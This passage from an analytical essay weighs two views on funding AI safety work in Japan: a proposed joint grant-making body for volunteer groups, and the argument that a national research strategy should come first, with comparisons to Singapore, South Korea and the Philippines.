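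The new system would reduce the work by less than it reduces the number of applications, because a request for $2.1 million needs more detail than a request for one salary. If an individual application takes 20 hours and a joint one takes 100, the 100 separate applications would take 2,000 hours and the new system would take 900 (400 for the individuals and 500 for the body). The number of applications would fall by 75% but the time by only 55%, and somebody would still have to judge the 20 requests.

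Koskinen has budgeted very little for that. He expects setting up the body and managing applications to cost about $26,000, or 6% of a $426,000 fund, and not much more for a larger one. This would pay for less than half of one employee, who would have to compare the requests, check how the recipients spent the money, report to the funders and deal with Japanese accounting rules.

If the groups applied through a joint body, a refusal would also affect all of them. Suppose each application has a one in ten chance of being accepted, and each decision is independent. An individual who applies to five funders then has a 41% chance of at least one grant, so about eight of the 20 would get something. A joint body that applies to the same five funders has the same 41% chance, but in the other 59% of cases all 20 people get nothing. The body would have to improve the odds to be worth this risk. It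 might, since a funder could trust local people who know the applicants, but the groups should remain free to apply separately.

Knowing the applicants also creates conflicts of interest. In a community of about 100, the people who choose the recipients will be judging friends, and perhaps their own organisations. The body would need outside judges for some decisions and a rule that nobody votes on a group they help to run. If it also published its refusals, with the applicants' permission, funders could check whether it ever rejects applicants its members know well.

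Japan seems to have tried a local funding intermediary before. The AI Alignment Network grew out of a 2023 conference that Conjecture, a British AI safety company, held with the Japanese company Araya. In early 2024 AI Safety Tokyo described the network as a new Japanese funding organisation. Koichi Takahashi of the state research institute RIKEN spoke for it that June, in a talk called *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*. Two years later Koskinen listed it with almost no budget. Funders should ask why it had so little money to grant before they support another local intermediary.

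The new body would be a legal entity in Japan, so it could receive foreign money and employ people who can't accept a foreign grant themselves, a problem that better applications cannot solve. Koskinen also wants to build up reserves so that the body can offer longer contracts. Volunteers are already doing the paperwork. A first fund of $400,000 to $500,000 would be enough to test the plan.

### Why the institute's money does not reach them

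The $2.1 million is less than 4% of the institute's latest supplementary budget. Koskinen has looked into getting the money there and is pessimistic.

He thinks that the institute's priorities are part of the reason, and that the trade ministry and the agency that houses the institute mainly want to attract AI investment to Japan. Official documents partly support him. In the national AI plan of July, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) complains that Japan fell further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment in 2025, and calls for wider use and more data centres. But the plan also calls for controls, institutions and policies that make AI safe. Japan AISI says its safety work should reduce risks and drive innovation. Its definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and mentions physical, psychological and economic risks, but not loss of control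 over AI, which many of the volunteers worry about most.

Koskinen also says that many of the institute's leaders still work as executives at large technology companies, which leaves them little time and may divide their loyalties. The institute's own overview, J-AISI (2026), lists an outside job only for the executive director, who also works for an insurance group. It lists none for the three deputies.

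Paperwork is probably a bigger obstacle, because a small grant requires about as much of it as a large contract. According to Koskinen, public money for outside safety research in Japan mostly goes through NEDO, a state agency that commissions industrial research, and GENIAC, a programme that subsidises computing for AI developers. Both are suited to companies and consortia. A volunteer group without employees or audited accounts would struggle to win such a contract, let alone manage one. The institute's documents contain no rule against paying charities, but they contain no procedure for it either.

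Koskinen calls the budget "overabundant", but it was meant for particular tasks, so officials could not simply give some of it to a reading group.

Two indirect routes look more promising than a grant. RIKEN, where Takahashi works, has a partnership agreement with the institute that covers joint research. A RIKEN team could propose a joint project and employ one or two people from the volunteer groups. The institute also has to find about 30 new staff, and the groups could refer some of the dozens of people they know who want to work on safety in Japan. So far they mostly run events together. Koskinen says building a closer relationship would take many meetings with officials, and that some people he knows would do this for a salary but none would do it unpaid.

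### The argument for strategy first

Ajay argues that Japan lacks the computing power to bargain with the United States or China and can't match their salaries. Meanwhile, companies across Asia are adopting advanced models faster than governments learn to control them. Ajay concludes that a middle-sized country should choose a problem it is well placed to solve, such as checking what a deployed model is doing, and become known for it. That would give good researchers a reason to come and officials something to offer their foreign counterparts. Ajay writes that "capital allocation won't change anything at all" for a country that has not made this choice.

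Ajay uses Singapore, South Korea and the Philippines as evidence. Singapore published its research priorities in 2025, revised them in 2026 and concentrated on testing and verification. FAR.AI announced its Singapore office in the same month as the revision, though Ajay admits one may not have caused the other.

The order of events in Singapore does not really support the argument, and money and strategy seem to have helped each other there. Well before the first Consensus, the government was funding the centre that became its safety institute. SASH grew quickly only after foreign donors supported it. People from the funded organisations then helped write the strategy. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 document lists Clement Neo, whose research group SASH started, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave SASH money.

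South Korea is a similar case. A representative of its institute said on a FAR.AI panel that the institute evaluates every model in the national contest every six months, and Ajay thinks this regular work makes it attractive to talented people. But the contest also had generous public funding, and it isn't clear that researchers have moved to South Korea because of the contest.

The Philippines is a better example. Safe AI Philippines and AI4PH got legislators to listen to them without any publicly known large grant, because they had a clear purpose and specific proposals about auditing and whistleblowers. But Congress has not passed the law, and the groups' work has not yet created many jobs. Low pay continues to push trained people abroad.

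Whether Japan lacks a strategy is also debatable. Japan AISI describes a good deal of work on international standards. Its staff help run the Japanese side of the main international committee on AI standards, and have led the drafting of two national standards. The institute is also studying how to certify systems in which people and machines work together, and has working groups on robots and healthcare. Together, these projects could become a specialism in standards for AI that works alongside people, which would suit a country with a large robotics industry. The institute may also be moving towards testing. In March 2026 it described six teams, including ones for standards and for the use of AI. By July its organisation chart showed three teams, one for planning, one for evaluation and research, and one for security.

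Ajay's criticism that Japan explains its aims badly is better supported. The institute publishes guides on many subjects, but does not say in them which unsolved problem it most wants outside researchers, such as those at Shiba AI Lab, to work on. Ajay also complains that its staff do not appear on panels at FAR.AI's events or the World AI Conference in Shanghai, though they do attend other international meetings. The institute co-hosted a forum in Hiroshima in January 2026 and spoke at the India summit in February. It seems to be more visible to governments than to independent researchers.

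### Where they agree, and what would settle it

Ajay and Koskinen agree that the institute has trouble turning its budget into useful work and that many officials know little about advanced AI. They think the Japanese public would take the risks seriously. Ajay accepts that Japan has a funding problem, and Koskinen accepts that some applicants have poorly developed plans. Both say skilled people can't see a career in Japan. Koskinen thinks this is because nobody will pay them, while Ajay thinks it is because nobody has told them what they would be working on.

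Evidence from AI Safety Tokyo supported both views before the dispute began. In 2025 Rogers wrote that the group lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money. But Rogers added that money can buy people's time, and that the group could run bootcamps and manage research if it could pay one full-time employee.

A salary for one organiser would help AI Safety Tokyo whatever the Cabinet Office decides, so Ajay goes too far in saying that money would change nothing. Ajay's point is much stronger against the full $2.1 million, because 35 researchers without shared problems or experienced supervisors could easily produce 35 unrelated projects. Koskinen's plan covers hiring numbers at length but includes little about what the researchers would study.

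A funder could test the disagreement by paying about seven people for two years without telling them what to work on. If most were still doing safety research in Japan a year after the grants ended, and institutes or companies were using some of their work, Koskinen would have a strong case for the larger fund. If they had left, or had published papers that nobody used, Ajay's explanation would look more plausible. The institute could instead publish three problems it wants solved and offer data and regular meetings but no grants. Ajay's view would gain support if researchers and foreign funders came forward anyway, and Koskinen's would if people were interested but couldn't afford to do the work.

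Paying someone to spend a year on a strategy for Japan would make sense under either theory. Ajay is already drafting one alongside a full-time job. Koskinen estimates that the year would cost $60,000, and the person hired could meet the officials whom volunteers have no time to see and ask the researchers what they could realistically do.
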